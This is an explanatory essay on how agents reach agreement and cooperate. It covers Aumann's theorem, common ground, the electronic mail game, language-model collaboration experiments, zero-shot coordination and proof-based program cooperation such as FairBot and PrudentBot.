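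Some theorists think that rational people would never start out this far apart. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions nevertheless "disagree heartily", which might count against Harsanyi's view. He didn't think this was conclusive, because such people may still suspect each other of systematic bias.

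Agents also need to know that they share a prior and a method. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (Harvey Lederman, 2015) sets out assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his statement of the theorem leaves out. Two of them are that it is common knowledge among the agents which prior they share, and that it is common knowledge that each of them updates it by the standard rule. In the card example, Ben could rule out the 3 only because he knew how Ann would have reasoned if she had been looking at a high card. If he had thought she might be guessing, he would have learned much less from her "one half".

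The result can still hold approximately when these conditions are nearly met. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that the gap between two people's posteriors shrinks to zero as their beliefs about each other approach common knowledge. Ziv Hellman showed in 2013 that people with similar priors will have similar posteriors if those posteriors are common knowledge.

Aumann's theorem is about beliefs, not preferences. Bill and Rose could have common knowledge of every fact about their caps, including how much each values the red and blue ones, and each would still do better by keeping the cap they have. Conflicting preferences can even prevent agreement on beliefs, because Aumann's speakers reach common knowledge by telling each other their posteriors and trusting what they hear. A seller who thinks a bicycle has one good year left may gain by saying it has three, so a buyer who knows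 this has reason to ignore him.

### A simulation with and without shared goals

*An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor, 2021) tested theory of mind and goal alignment separately in an early simulation of active-inference agents. Two agents were placed on a ring of 60 cells. Each had two equally attractive food sources, one that both agents wanted and one that only it wanted. An agent could stay still or move one cell in either direction, but it didn't know its position on the ring. Its main clue was a chemical sensor that gave a yes-or-no signal, with "yes" more likely near food. One agent had a very reliable sensor and the other had a very poor one.

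Both agents could see how far away the other was and which way it had just moved. In two of the four conditions, the weak agent also had theory of mind. It knew which targets its partner wanted, so it could work out its own position from the partner's movements. For example, if the strong agent stopped moving, it had probably reached a target, and the weak agent could see how many cells away that was.

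Kaufmann and colleagues set goal alignment with a number γ between 0 and 1:

desires = shared target + (1 − γ) × private target

In the two conditions with alignment, γ was 1, so both agents ignored their private targets. In the other two, it was 0. Kaufmann and colleagues ran each condition 180 times from different starting positions. They scored the pair as a group by how closely the agents' positions across all the runs clustered around the food.

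| Condition | Weak agent | Group score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ability | Slower and less accurate than the strong agent | Poor |
| Theory of mind only | Faster than with neither | No clear improvement |
| Goal alignment only | Slower than with theory of mind only | Better |
| Both | Clearly better | Best |

The two abilities complemented each other. With two possible targets, a partner that has stopped moving could be at either one, so the weak agent may draw the wrong conclusion about where it is. Removing the private targets removes that ambiguity, but this doesn't help a weak agent without theory of mind, because it doesn't use its partner's movements. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that too much theory of mind could also do harm, because an agent that relies heavily on a confident partner will copy the partner's mistakes.

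The result from Kaufmann and colleagues is weak evidence that shared reasoning aligns goals, because they set the alignment themselves by deleting the private targets, an operation they admit "may seem quite artificial". The agents also lost nothing by this, since the shared target was just as attractive as the private ones and both agents could use it. Making the agents pursue only the shared target was bound to help the group, because its success depended on reaching that target.

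The conditions without goal alignment are more informative about Leventov's argument. In those conditions, both agents reasoned the same way, apart from the quality of their sensors and the weak agent's theory of mind, but they still pursued their private targets about as often as the shared one.

Kaufmann and colleagues call the study exploratory and its results illustrative. They interpret the group itself as an active-inference agent with its own generative model. *As One and Many* (2025) reports that no earlier work had determined what such a group-level model contains, and proposes a way to do so.

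### Predicting a partner and caring about it

A later study gave similar agents a real conflict. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, had pairs of agents play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent modelled its partner as having the same basic structure as itself. The researchers varied how well it could learn about its partner and how much it cared about its partner's payoff. An agent valued each outcome at

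(1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × partner's payoff

where λ measures how much it cares. When λ was 0, agents that didn't learn about their partner never reached mutual cooperation. Neither did agents that learned about their partner's habits. When agents that learned had a λ of 0.6, both cooperated in 95% of rounds.

The difference follows from the formula. With λ at 0.6, cooperating is worth 3 whatever the partner does. If the partner cooperates, both get 3, and if the partner defects, the partner's payoff of 5 contributes 0.6 × 5 = 3. Defecting is worth only 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The agent therefore prefers to cooperate in every case, so it is no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

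The caring agent also keeps cooperating with a partner that always defects. When Albarracin and colleagues paired caring agents with self-interested ones, the caring agent ended up about 5 points behind per round, the largest gap the game allows. Learning about the partner didn't protect it, because even a correct prediction of defection gave it no reason to stop cooperating.

Better prediction did help when both agents cared a moderate amount. The table shows how often both cooperated when they had the same λ.

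| λ of both agents | Without learning about the partner | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.4 | 28.5% | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.7% | 99.1% |

Albarracin and colleagues conclude that predicting a partner doesn't produce cooperation unless the agent also values what happens to the partner. Their main comparison can't establish this in general, because its agents considered only the current round, where no prediction gives a self-interested agent a reason to cooperate. In another test, agents with a λ of 0.3 played with a tit-for-tat partner. They cooperated 47% of the time when they considered one round and 95% when they considered two. Considering the second round let them take into account that the partner's future cooperation depended on their own.

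A supporter of Leventov could reply that λ is an ethical setting, so agents with different values of λ don't share a methodology. But the self-interested pairs defected even though both agents had the same λ, so cooperation depended on how much weight the agents gave each other, not on whether they gave the same weight.

### When shared methods help

The two towns could avoid their misunderstanding about the river by deciding in advance what "healthy" means and how to measure it. If they chose to count fish, they would need to count them the same way, and each would need to know that the other was doing so. Their old opinions about the river would matter less as the counts built up. This would work best if neither town could gain by reporting false numbers, or if each could check the other's count.

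Shared methods can also remove a conflict that exists only because of a mistake. Suppose the downstream town wants to close a factory upstream because it believes the factory is killing the fish. If both towns accept the same test and it shows that the factory is harmless, the dispute ends. If the test shows that the factory is to blame, they will agree about that too, but still have to decide whether the jobs or the fish matter more and which town should bear the loss.

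## Can agents cooperate without common ground?

The two towns that agreed to count fish already had a lot in common. Each knew what the other meant by "fish" and "count", and each expected the other to answer its letters. Agents that meet as strangers may have much less in common. Some theorists think such agents can't cooperate at all until they find common ground, while others think a good way of fixing mistakes can take its place.

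### What joint activity takes for granted

The psychologist Herbert Clark (2025) argues in *Common Ground* that joint activity is impossible without the right common ground. Two tennis players have to assume that they both know the rules, can serve and volley, can see the court and are committed to this game. People in conversation make similar assumptions about their language and surroundings. Some common ground comes from belonging to the same community, as when two doctors say "infarction" without explaining it. Some comes from shared experience. For example, a listener can understand "over there" only if they can see where the speaker is pointing.

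Clark builds on the philosopher David Lewis, who published an analysis of conventions in 1969. If two people agree to meet at the British Museum at noon, their agreement gives each of them a basis for expecting the other to turn up. In Clark's version of Lewis's definition, a fact p is common ground for a group if there is some basis b such that:

- everyone has information that b holds;
- b indicates to everyone that everyone has that information;
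- b indicates to everyone that p.

This avoids the endless list of "each knows that each knows" statements, which nobody could work through. Clark calculates that the first four levels contain 30 propositions for two people and more than 11,000 for ten.

Lewis thought that languages themselves rest on conventions, so strangers need some common ground even to talk.

### The electronic mail game

Two people can rely on an invitation to meet only if both know that it arrived. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed how much can depend on that knowledge. The version below takes its story, a trip to the cinema, from *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game* (de Jaegher, 2007) and its payoffs from *Rubinstein's Proof* (Vanderschraaf, 2001).

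Ann and Ben want to watch a good film together. It is on television with probability 0.51 and at the cinema with probability 0.49, and only Ann knows which. Each gets 2 if they both stay in when the film is on television or both go out when it is at the cinema. Anyone who goes out alone gets −4, and all other payoffs are 0.

When the film is at the cinema, Ann's computer emails Ben's. His computer automatically confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Suppose 1% of messages are lost. Ann and Ben can each see only what their own computer has sent and received.

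1. If the film is on television, Ann's computer sends nothing and she stays in.
2. If Ben has received nothing, the chance that the film is on television is 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.49 × 0.01), or about 99%. He stays in.
3. Suppose Ann's computer has sent one message and had no reply. Either her message went missing (probability 0.01), or it arrived and Ben's confirmation went missing (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The chance that Ben received nothing, and is staying in, is therefore 0.01 / 0.0199, or 50.25%. Going out is worth at most 0.5025 × (−4) + 0.4975 × 2, which is about −1. Staying in is worth 0, so she stays in.
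4. Suppose Ben has received one message and had no reply to his confirmation. By the same calculation, it is slightly more likely that his confirmation went missing than that Ann's reply did. If it did, Ann has heard nothing back and is staying in, so he stays in too.

The argument repeats for every later message. After 50 messages, both know that the film is at the cinema, both know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, but they still stay in. A more reliable connection doesn't help, because if each message is lost with probability ε, the chance that the lost message was your own is 1 / (2 − ε), which is more than one half however small ε is. Ann and Ben average 1.02 each, the same as they would get without email. If Ann always went to the cinema when the film was there, and Ben went whenever her first message arrived, they would average nearly 2.

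The automatic confirmations cause the trouble. Without them, Ann has no missing reply to worry about, and her message has a 99% chance of arriving. If Ben goes out when he gets it, Ann's expected payoff from going out is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94, so she goes out.

In de Jaegher's version, people choose whether to send messages, and they can "confirm" a message they never received. Each message slightly lowers the sender's payoff. Long chains of confirmations are still Nash equilibria, but only equilibria with at most one confirmation pass the standard tests of whether an equilibrium would last. The long chains depend on a threat to punish false confirmations. To carry out the threat, a person would have to stay at home and still send a misleading reply, even though sending it lowers their own payoff.

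*Faulty Communication* found that Rubinstein's conclusion about the email game holds with more realistic timing and more than two players, and may hold even when people choose whether to communicate. However, *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* found that players can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough, given the payoffs.

The game is weaker evidence for Clark's view than it first appears. Ann and Ben have a lot of common ground, since both know the payoffs, the failure rate and how the other will reason. This shared knowledge lets Ben's doubt at the second step spread to every later one. If Ben simply went out whenever he got an invitation, and Ann knew it, they would see the film.

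### Ordering a pizza with two models

Clark doesn't expect people to reach perfect common ground in practice. They build common ground through a process he calls "grounding", in which they query, repeat and confirm what they hear until they understand it "well enough for current purposes".

In *Mind Reading at Work* (2021), Peter Wallis argues that conversation needs less than common ground. He starts from the theory of codes, where sender and receiver must have exactly the same model. A single bit can transmit *War and Peace* if both know that the message is either that book or some other. Early researchers on language and computers assumed that people share a model like this and tried to write it down, but it involved too much knowledge. Wallis concludes that each person in a conversation has an independent model of what the other wants, rather than a shared model, and that the conversation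 is a negotiation between the two.

He illustrates this with a telephone system for ordering pizza. It has a library of behaviours, which are procedures for handling particular kinds of request, and the designer tags each one with the goal it achieves. Behaviour B17 is tagged "order a pizza" and has slots for the toppings a caller wants and doesn't want. A caller asks for pepperoni, peppers and no olives, without mentioning pizza. The system finds that B17 fits these words best, reads the tag and replies that the caller wants to order a pizza. It does this by filling slots and looking up a label, though it looks like mind reading. It has only instructions for making a pizza, not the mental picture of one that the caller may have.

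Such a system will often guess wrong, so Wallis relies on the way people repair conversations. His account of this comes from conversation analysis, the detailed study of recorded talk. A reply that fits what came before goes unnoticed. When a reply doesn't fit, the listener looks for a reason. If a customer asks whether a shop sells stamps and the shopkeeper says "first or second class?", the customer works out at once that the answer is yes. If the listener can't find a reason, as when someone asks for a "sixth class stamp", they object, perhaps just by saying "Sorry?", and keep objecting until the conversation is back on track.

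The pizza system can do this too. If someone rings it for a taxi, it names the pizzeria and asks how it can help. If a caller wants "absolutely no olives", the system might take the extra word as a hint of an allergy and ask whether olive oil is all right. If that guess is wrong, the caller hears one odd question, which the system can explain as a check for allergies. Repair makes fairly poor mind reading tolerable. A system that guessed right four times in five would get only one call in 25 wrong after a single correction, if its second guess were as good as its first.

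But the repair loop itself seems to be common ground. A caller who says "Sorry?" relies on the system to treat this as a request to repeat what it just said. Wallis says that people follow these rules because others expect them to, and he repeats the psychologist Michael Tomasello's point that society may lock up those who can't. The caller and the system also share English, including the word "olives". Wallis's argument therefore shows that two parties can cooperate without a shared model of the pizza, but it doesn't show that they can cooperate without common ground.

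Wallis could reply that his system shares no common ground with the caller because it has no beliefs about what the caller believes. Whether this reply works depends on how common ground is defined. In *The Evolutionary Foundations of Common Ground*, Armstrong (2023) argues that it is a body of publicly available information that a group uses to guide its interactions and keeps updating as they proceed. On his view, many social animals have common ground without any beliefs about one another's beliefs. The pizza system might then share some with its caller as soon as it reads back the order.

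The argument also covers only conversations about a task, where a designer can list the likely goals in advance. Wallis reports no trials of the system. When a caller orders a pizza, both parties want to repair any misunderstanding, because the caller wants dinner and the pizzeria wants to sell it. In the game of Chicken, a driver may gain by pretending not to hear. Agents with different concepts of fairness may also understand each other perfectly and still disagree, and repair does not settle that dispute.

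Repair depends on the speaker learning that the listener is puzzled. Ye, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground*, simulated a network of agents that pass on items such as slang words and try to judge which ones everyone knows. Some listeners' responses never reached the speaker. When speakers took silence as acceptance and had many items to choose from, common ground collapsed, and most agents ended up with unrelated ideas of what others knew. When responses often went missing but speakers took silence as rejection, the whole population settled on the same common ground.

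### Misunderstandings that work

Some misunderstandings never prompt a repair, because nothing goes wrong. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) simulated agents playing a signalling game from separate rooms. The sender sees a red or green light and sends a word to the receiver, who then opens or closes a switch. Each colour has one right action, and both agents get a reward of 1 if the receiver takes it and −1 otherwise. They take turns as sender and receiver. Neither sees the other's room or knows in advance which action goes with which colour.

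Suppose closing the switch is right for red and opening it is right for green. Ann says "ba" when her light is red, and Ben closes the switch when he hears it. But Ben says "ba" when his own light is green, and Ann opens the switch when she hears it. Every round succeeds, although they use the word for different colours. If Ann assumes that Ben uses the word as she does, she will wrongly conclude that opening the switch is right for red.

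Kondylidis and colleagues checked for this by asking whether the sender, on hearing its own word, would have done what the receiver did. They ran each condition 1,000 times, with 10,000 rounds before they changed who could play with whom and 10,000 after.

| Group | Reward before the change | Sender's intent met | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, then a third joins | 1.00 | 49% | 0.80 |
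| Three agents who all interact, then a fourth joins | 0.99 | 98% | 0.99 |
| Three agents, two of whom interact only after the change | 0.99 | 50% | 0.71 |

The 49% is an average of two different outcomes. In about 40% of runs, the pair used the words the same way almost every time, and in another 40% they almost never did. Both kinds of pair earned the full reward, so the rewards alone couldn't be used to tell them apart. Pairs with shared meanings could usually absorb a newcomer, but pairs with opposite meanings usually couldn't.

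A third agent makes the difference because it has to understand two others. If Ann says "ba" to mean red and Ben says it to mean green, Cat can't respond correctly to both, so Ann and Ben have to use the same word for red. When each of the three has to understand the other two, they must all use the words the same way, which is why all three have to interact. If Ann and Ben talk only to Cat, they have to use the same words as each other, but Cat can still use those words the opposite way when she speaks to them. Kondylidis and colleagues found the same problem with four agents in two groups whose members couldn't talk within their own group. They suggest that two agents who need shared meanings should start with a third, who can leave later.

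The failure to adapt may be less severe outside the simulation. The agents gradually stopped trying random actions, and had stopped entirely by halfway through the first phase, so they had little chance to discover new habits when a partner arrived. They also based their actions on the word alone. A listener who tracked who was speaking could learn to treat Ann's "ba" and Ben's "ba" as different words, as people do with dialects.

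### The collaboration gap

Language models start with much more common ground than these agents, since they learn from large amounts of human text. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is enough for them to work together. They gave each of two models a copy of the same six-by-six maze with about half the cells hidden. Together, the two copies showed every cell. The models had to agree on each move before making it, and could talk in any format for up to 50 turns. The score measured how far along the route they got, with 1 for reaching the goal.

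In a test of 32 models, about half solved mazes nearly perfectly when they worked alone and saw the full maze. Only about a third did clearly worse alone when the same information was split into two partial maps. But almost all did reliably worse when they had to work with a copy of themselves, so the problem was mostly collaborating, rather than combining the maps.

In one conversation, two copies of Grok 3 used coordinates to describe the maze. One gave the row first without saying so, and the other gave the column first. Neither noticed, because the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) look the same either way. When the second copy said there was a wall at (1,2), the first saw an open path there on its own map, but it accepted the claim and gave up a move that might have been possible. Open disagreement would have been useful here, but it was less common between copies of the same model,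 where the odds of any conflict were about 40% lower than between different models.

The order in which models spoke also mattered. The table shows the scores for o3, a strong reasoning model from OpenAI, and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

| Opens the conversation | Partner | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | o3 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 |

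When o3 went first, it explained how it numbered the rows and columns, listed every cell it could see and asked about the ones it couldn't. When GPT-4.1 mini went first, it described only the cells next to the start and proposed no system for naming the rest. In those conversations, o3 partly copied the looser style and stopped trying to establish the whole map.

This suggested a remedy that Davidson and colleagues call relay inference, in which a strong model writes the opening message and a weak model then takes its place. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the scores of two weak models. o3 could see only half the maze, so its message didn't give them the answer. The longer the weak models had talked before o3 joined, the less it helped.

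These results support Clark more than Wallis. The weak models could repair misunderstandings at any point, but did much better when someone set up common ground at the start. The gap varies between language models, though. The newest models in the test date from 2025, and the best collaborators lost little, with two copies of Grok 3 mini scoring 0.90. Both models also had the same goal in the maze, so the study doesn't show how they would manage with different goals.

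Language models also have trouble following what a larger group has agreed. In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) recorded groups in which three people each saw one side of a Lego structure and together told a fourth how to build it. Language models given a record of the speech, gestures and moves struggled to track both the progress of the build and what the group believed.

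### When a partner no longer needs watching

Establishing common ground takes effort, but it can make later cooperation easier. In *Common Ground Provides a Mental Shortcut in Agent-Agent Interaction* (2024), van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn simulated pairs playing a cooperative card game called The Game. The players place cards numbered 2 to 99 on four piles, two counting up and two counting down. They can't see or discuss each other's hands. A player who puts down a high card too soon can make a partner's lower card unplayable.

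The agents differed in how eager they were to play extra cards, and after each round they adjusted to their partner's play. Once its partner's behaviour and the score had both stopped changing, an agent assumed that it had common ground and stopped modelling its partner. Pairs that reached this point together kept scoring between 87 and 90 cards, although every deck was different. The reported statistics imply that these pairs played about 2.6 more cards per game than agents that considered only their own benefit.

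If one agent stopped modelling its partner too early, while the partner was still changing, the pair slowly drifted back towards selfish play. If both stopped too early, they drifted back faster. The agents could reverse this only by modelling each other again, but those that had stopped had no way to notice that they should.

The agents had "common ground" only in a fairly weak sense. They had found two different habits that worked together, much like Ann and Ben with their word "ba", but neither checked what the other believed. The simulation shows that stable habits can replace constantly inferring what a partner thinks, but it doesn't show that the partners understood each other.

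### Meeting with a method but no conventions

Agents that meet only once can't develop shared habits. Researchers study this case as zero-shot coordination, in which designers agree on a training method but not on any conventions, and then train their agents separately. The test is how well the agents cooperate the first time they meet.

Agents usually learn cooperative games by self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. This works well until the agent has to play with a partner it didn't train with. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with ten levers. Two players each pull one lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, an agent soon settles on one of the nine. But a separately trained agent has probably settled on a different one, so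 they match one time in nine and average about 0.11 points. If both chose the tenth lever, they would always match and score 0.9.

Other-Play finds this solution by removing arbitrary differences between actions. A symmetry is a way of relabelling a game that leaves it unchanged, such as swapping any of the nine equal levers. During training, the agent plays with a copy of itself whose labels have been shuffled by a random symmetry φ. If J is the expected payoff, the method looks for the policy π with the highest value of

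average over all φ of J(π, φ(π))

A policy of pulling the third lever now scores 1/9 on average, because the shuffled copy is equally likely to pull any of the nine. Shuffling never changes the 0.9 lever, so pulling it scores 0.9. People often solve such problems by choosing whatever stands out. *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* notes that even ants and bacteria can coordinate this way, without reasoning about what others know.

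Hu and colleagues also tried Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored about 24 out of 25 with copies of themselves, but only about 2.5 with separately trained partners. One agent might have learned that a hint about red means "play your newest card", while another used blue for this. Shuffling the colours during training made such codes useless and raised the score with separately trained partners to about 15. Also training the agents to predict their own cards raised it to about 22.

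Symmetries can't remove every arbitrary choice. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed this with a two-round lever game in *A New Formalization, Method and Open Questions for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Suppose two players happen to pull the same one of two equal levers in the first round. They can match again by both staying or both switching. Relabelling the levers doesn't change either rule, so Other-Play can't choose between them. If one agent learns to stay and another learns to switch, they fail to match. The designers all need to add the same tie-breaking rule.

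In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if they came from a simple fixed policy, such as choosing at random. When the agent gets a hint in Hanabi that a card is red, it therefore infers only that the card is red. The agent learns the best way to play under that assumption, and the policy it learns can serve as the fixed policy for another stage of training. More complex conventions develop in a predictable order over these stages, so separately trained agents end up with similar ones. In Hanabi, they scored nearly as well with each other as with copies of themselves.

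This still takes some agreement in advance. The designers have to use the same starting policy and the same number of stages, and each has to trust that the other did. Agents that can read each other's programs may be able to check this instead of relying on trust.

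## What is a logical handshake, and why does it work?

Suppose Bill and Rose each write a program to decide whether to hand over their cap, and the two programs can read each other's code before they act. Rose's program doesn't have to rely on a promise that Bill could break, because it can work out from his code what his program will do.

In a logical handshake, each agent plays its part of a joint policy because it has established that the others will play theirs. Two agents would go through these steps:

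1. Each checks that the other ranks joint outcomes by the same social choice rule.
2. Each finds the joint policy that comes first under that rule.
3. Each checks that the other will play its part of this policy.
4. If both checks succeed, each plays its own part. Otherwise it does something else, such as playing its part of a Nash equilibrium.

If both programs rank outcomes by total payoff, mutual cooperation comes first with 6, followed by a lone defection with 5 and mutual defection with 2. Both programs therefore select mutual cooperation as their target and defect if a check fails. If two policies tied for first, the programs would also need the same tie-breaking rule.

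The agents have to be legible, meaning that others can reason correctly about what they will do. Even then, the third step looks circular, because Bill's and Rose's programs will each cooperate only if the other does. Most of the theory deals with this circularity. It assumes that both programs are aiming for mutual cooperation, so it doesn't help agents that rank outcomes by different rules.

### Why a traffic light is not enough

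Two drivers playing Chicken could avoid a crash by obeying a traffic light that picks one of them at random to go straight. A driver who sees red expects the other to go straight, so she gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight. A driver who sees green expects the other to swerve, so he gets 5 by going straight and 3 by swerving. Each averages 3, but would average 1.67 if they chose at random without a light. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because each player does best to follow their own signal if the other does the same.

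A light signaling Bill and Rose to cooperate would not work, because each would still do better by keeping their cap. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) notes that mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so changing the signals wouldn't help either.

In a handshake, however, Rose's action depends on Bill's program. If he replaces it with one that keeps his cap, her program will keep hers too, and he will get 1 instead of 3. He therefore does better with a program that cooperates.

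### CliqueBot and exact copies

Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this situation in 2004 as a game between the programs' authors. Each author submits a program, the programs receive each other's source code, and each program chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither author can gain by submitting a different one.

One such pair is two copies of CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If Bill and Rose both submit it, they get 3 each. If Bill submits anything else, Rose's CliqueBot defects and he gets at most 1. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gave the program its name and traces the idea to earlier papers by Howard and McAfee.

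Two copies of DefectBot, which defects whatever the other program's code is, are also a program equilibrium, because neither author can gain by switching to another program. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium in which the players don't randomise also corresponds to a program equilibrium. Letting programs read each other's code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

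CliqueBot's test is also fragile. If Rose adds a comment to her copy, or translates it into another programming language, the two programs defect against each other even though they do the same thing. Bill could give his program a list of acceptable partners, but he would have to think of them all in advance.

### FairBot and proof

Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs as numbers, so a statement about what a program will do becomes a statement about numbers.

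FairBot cannot be exploited as long as Peano Arithmetic is sound, meaning that everything provable in it is true. FairBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will, so whenever it cooperates, the other program does too. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is harder to see. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has an instruction to go first, so they seem bound to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them either gave the wrong answer or reached the right one by an invalid argument.

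The proof uses the symbol □, pronounced "box". □X means "there is a proof of X", and the arrow in X → Y means "if X, then Y". It also uses a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955:

If □X → X is provable, then X is provable.

By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can't prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" for every statement X, unless it is inconsistent. This is surprising, because a sound system seems like it should be able to prove that. But if Peano Arithmetic could prove it for "2 + 2 = 5", it could also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. A consistent system therefore can't prove that it will never prove 2 + 2 = 5, which means it can't prove its own consistency, as Kurt Gödel had already shown in 1931.

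Suppose Bill and Rose have each written their own version of FairBot. Let A be "Bill's program cooperates with Rose's" and B be "Rose's program cooperates with Bill's".

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. □B → A, and □A → B | Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. |
| 2. (□A and □B) → (A and B) | This combines the two halves of step 1. |
| 3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof of both statements gives a proof of each. |
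| 4. □(A and B) → (A and B) | This follows from steps 2 and 3. |
| 5. A and B | This follows from step 4 by Löb's theorem. |

The argument is a proof in Peano Arithmetic that both programs cooperate, so each program can find the proof it needs and cooperates. Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with the original result.

### How the proof avoids the circle

Löb's theorem does most of the work here, so its own proof shows how the programs escape the circle. Let X be "both programs cooperate". Step 4 says that □X → X. Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ (the Greek letter psi) that is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then X". The rest takes four steps:

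1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Proofs can be checked mechanically, so there is also a proof that Ψ has one. Ψ tells us that X follows from this, so X has a proof too. Therefore □Ψ → □X.
2. Since □X → X, it follows that □Ψ → X.
3. This is exactly what Ψ says, so we have just proved Ψ.
4. Ψ therefore has a proof, and by step 2, X is true.

The proof relies only on what each program does when it finds a proof. It never runs either program, so it avoids the endless loop of one program predicting the other predicting the first.

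Löb's theorem also explains why two FairBots don't defect, although mutual defection would be just as consistent. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects only if it finds none. Since a proof of defection doesn't make it defect, Löb's theorem can't be used to prove mutual defection.

A program can never get a payoff of 5 against FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only if the other program does. Critch uses this fact to answer an objection to FairBot's choice. If the two programs run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, changing one answer from "cooperate" to "defect" can't affect the other, so the change would seem to raise a program's payoff from 3 to 5. Critch replies that a program can't treat its answer as independent of the other program's.

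The two programs don't need the same axioms. According to Barasz and colleagues, they can cooperate if they share a core system in which Löb's theorem holds and which can prove that both programs accept everything it proves. One FairBot could have an axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent and the other an axiom that it is inconsistent, and they would still cooperate. But the FairBot with the false axiom would also cooperate with a program that cooperates only if Peano Arithmetic proves 2 + 2 = 5, and that program would defect against it.

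### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 3 from CooperateBot when it could get 5. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, so they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- Peano Arithmetic proves that the other program will cooperate with PrudentBot.
- Peano Arithmetic, with an added axiom saying that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, proves that the other program will defect against DefectBot.

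CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates even with DefectBot. The table shows the payoffs, with the program on the left first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because it can't find a proof that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot has to prove that none exists. Such a proof would contradict DefectBot's code, so ruling it out means proving that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which Peano Arithmetic can't do itself. If PrudentBot used Peano Arithmetic alone for both tests, it couldn't cooperate even with a copy of itself.

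Programs of this general type, which Barasz and colleagues call modal agents, base their actions only on what they can prove about how other programs act. Any modal agent that cooperates with FairBot but not with CooperateBot has to check how its partner treats some third program. The outcome of a match between two modal agents can be calculated in finite time, even though the agents themselves may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues tried to define what would make one modal agent the best, but every natural definition ran into problems.

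PrudentBot is also less impartial than the programs at the start of this section, which ranked outcomes by total payoff. When it exploits CooperateBot, their total payoff falls from 6 to 5.

### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a result that gives the same kind of cooperation with a shorter proof. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023), x stands for "everyone in the group cooperates". The group is trustworthy if □x → x is true, which means that it will cooperate if it can verify that it will. Payor's lemma is:

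If □(□x → x) → x is provable, then x is provable.

In other words, if a group will cooperate once it has verified that it is trustworthy, then it will cooperate.

| Step | In words |
|---|---|
| 1. x → (□x → x) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. This is true by logic alone. |
| 2. □x → □(□x → x) | If the group can verify that it cooperates, it can verify that it is trustworthy. |
| 3. □(□x → x) → x | By assumption, the group cooperates if it can verify that it is trustworthy. |
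| 4. □x → x | From steps 2 and 3, the group is trustworthy. |
| 5. □(□x → x) | We have just proved step 4, so the group can verify that it is trustworthy. |
| 6. x | From steps 3 and 5, the group cooperates. |

This proof uses only two rules about proof: if we have proved something, we can prove that it has a proof, and if we can prove both "X" and "if X, then Y", we can prove Y. It doesn't need a sentence like Ψ that refers to itself, or the rule that □X → □□X, which the proof of Löb's theorem used in its first step.

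In ordinary arithmetic, the lemma doesn't lead to a new kind of program because, as *Is there only one FairBot?* points out, Payor's condition for cooperating is equivalent to FairBot's. The lemma could matter more for agents that reason with probabilities, because Löb's theorem fails in some theories of uncertain reasoning. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) argues that a version of the lemma holds there. But an encyclopedia entry on *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes this extension only as a possibility.

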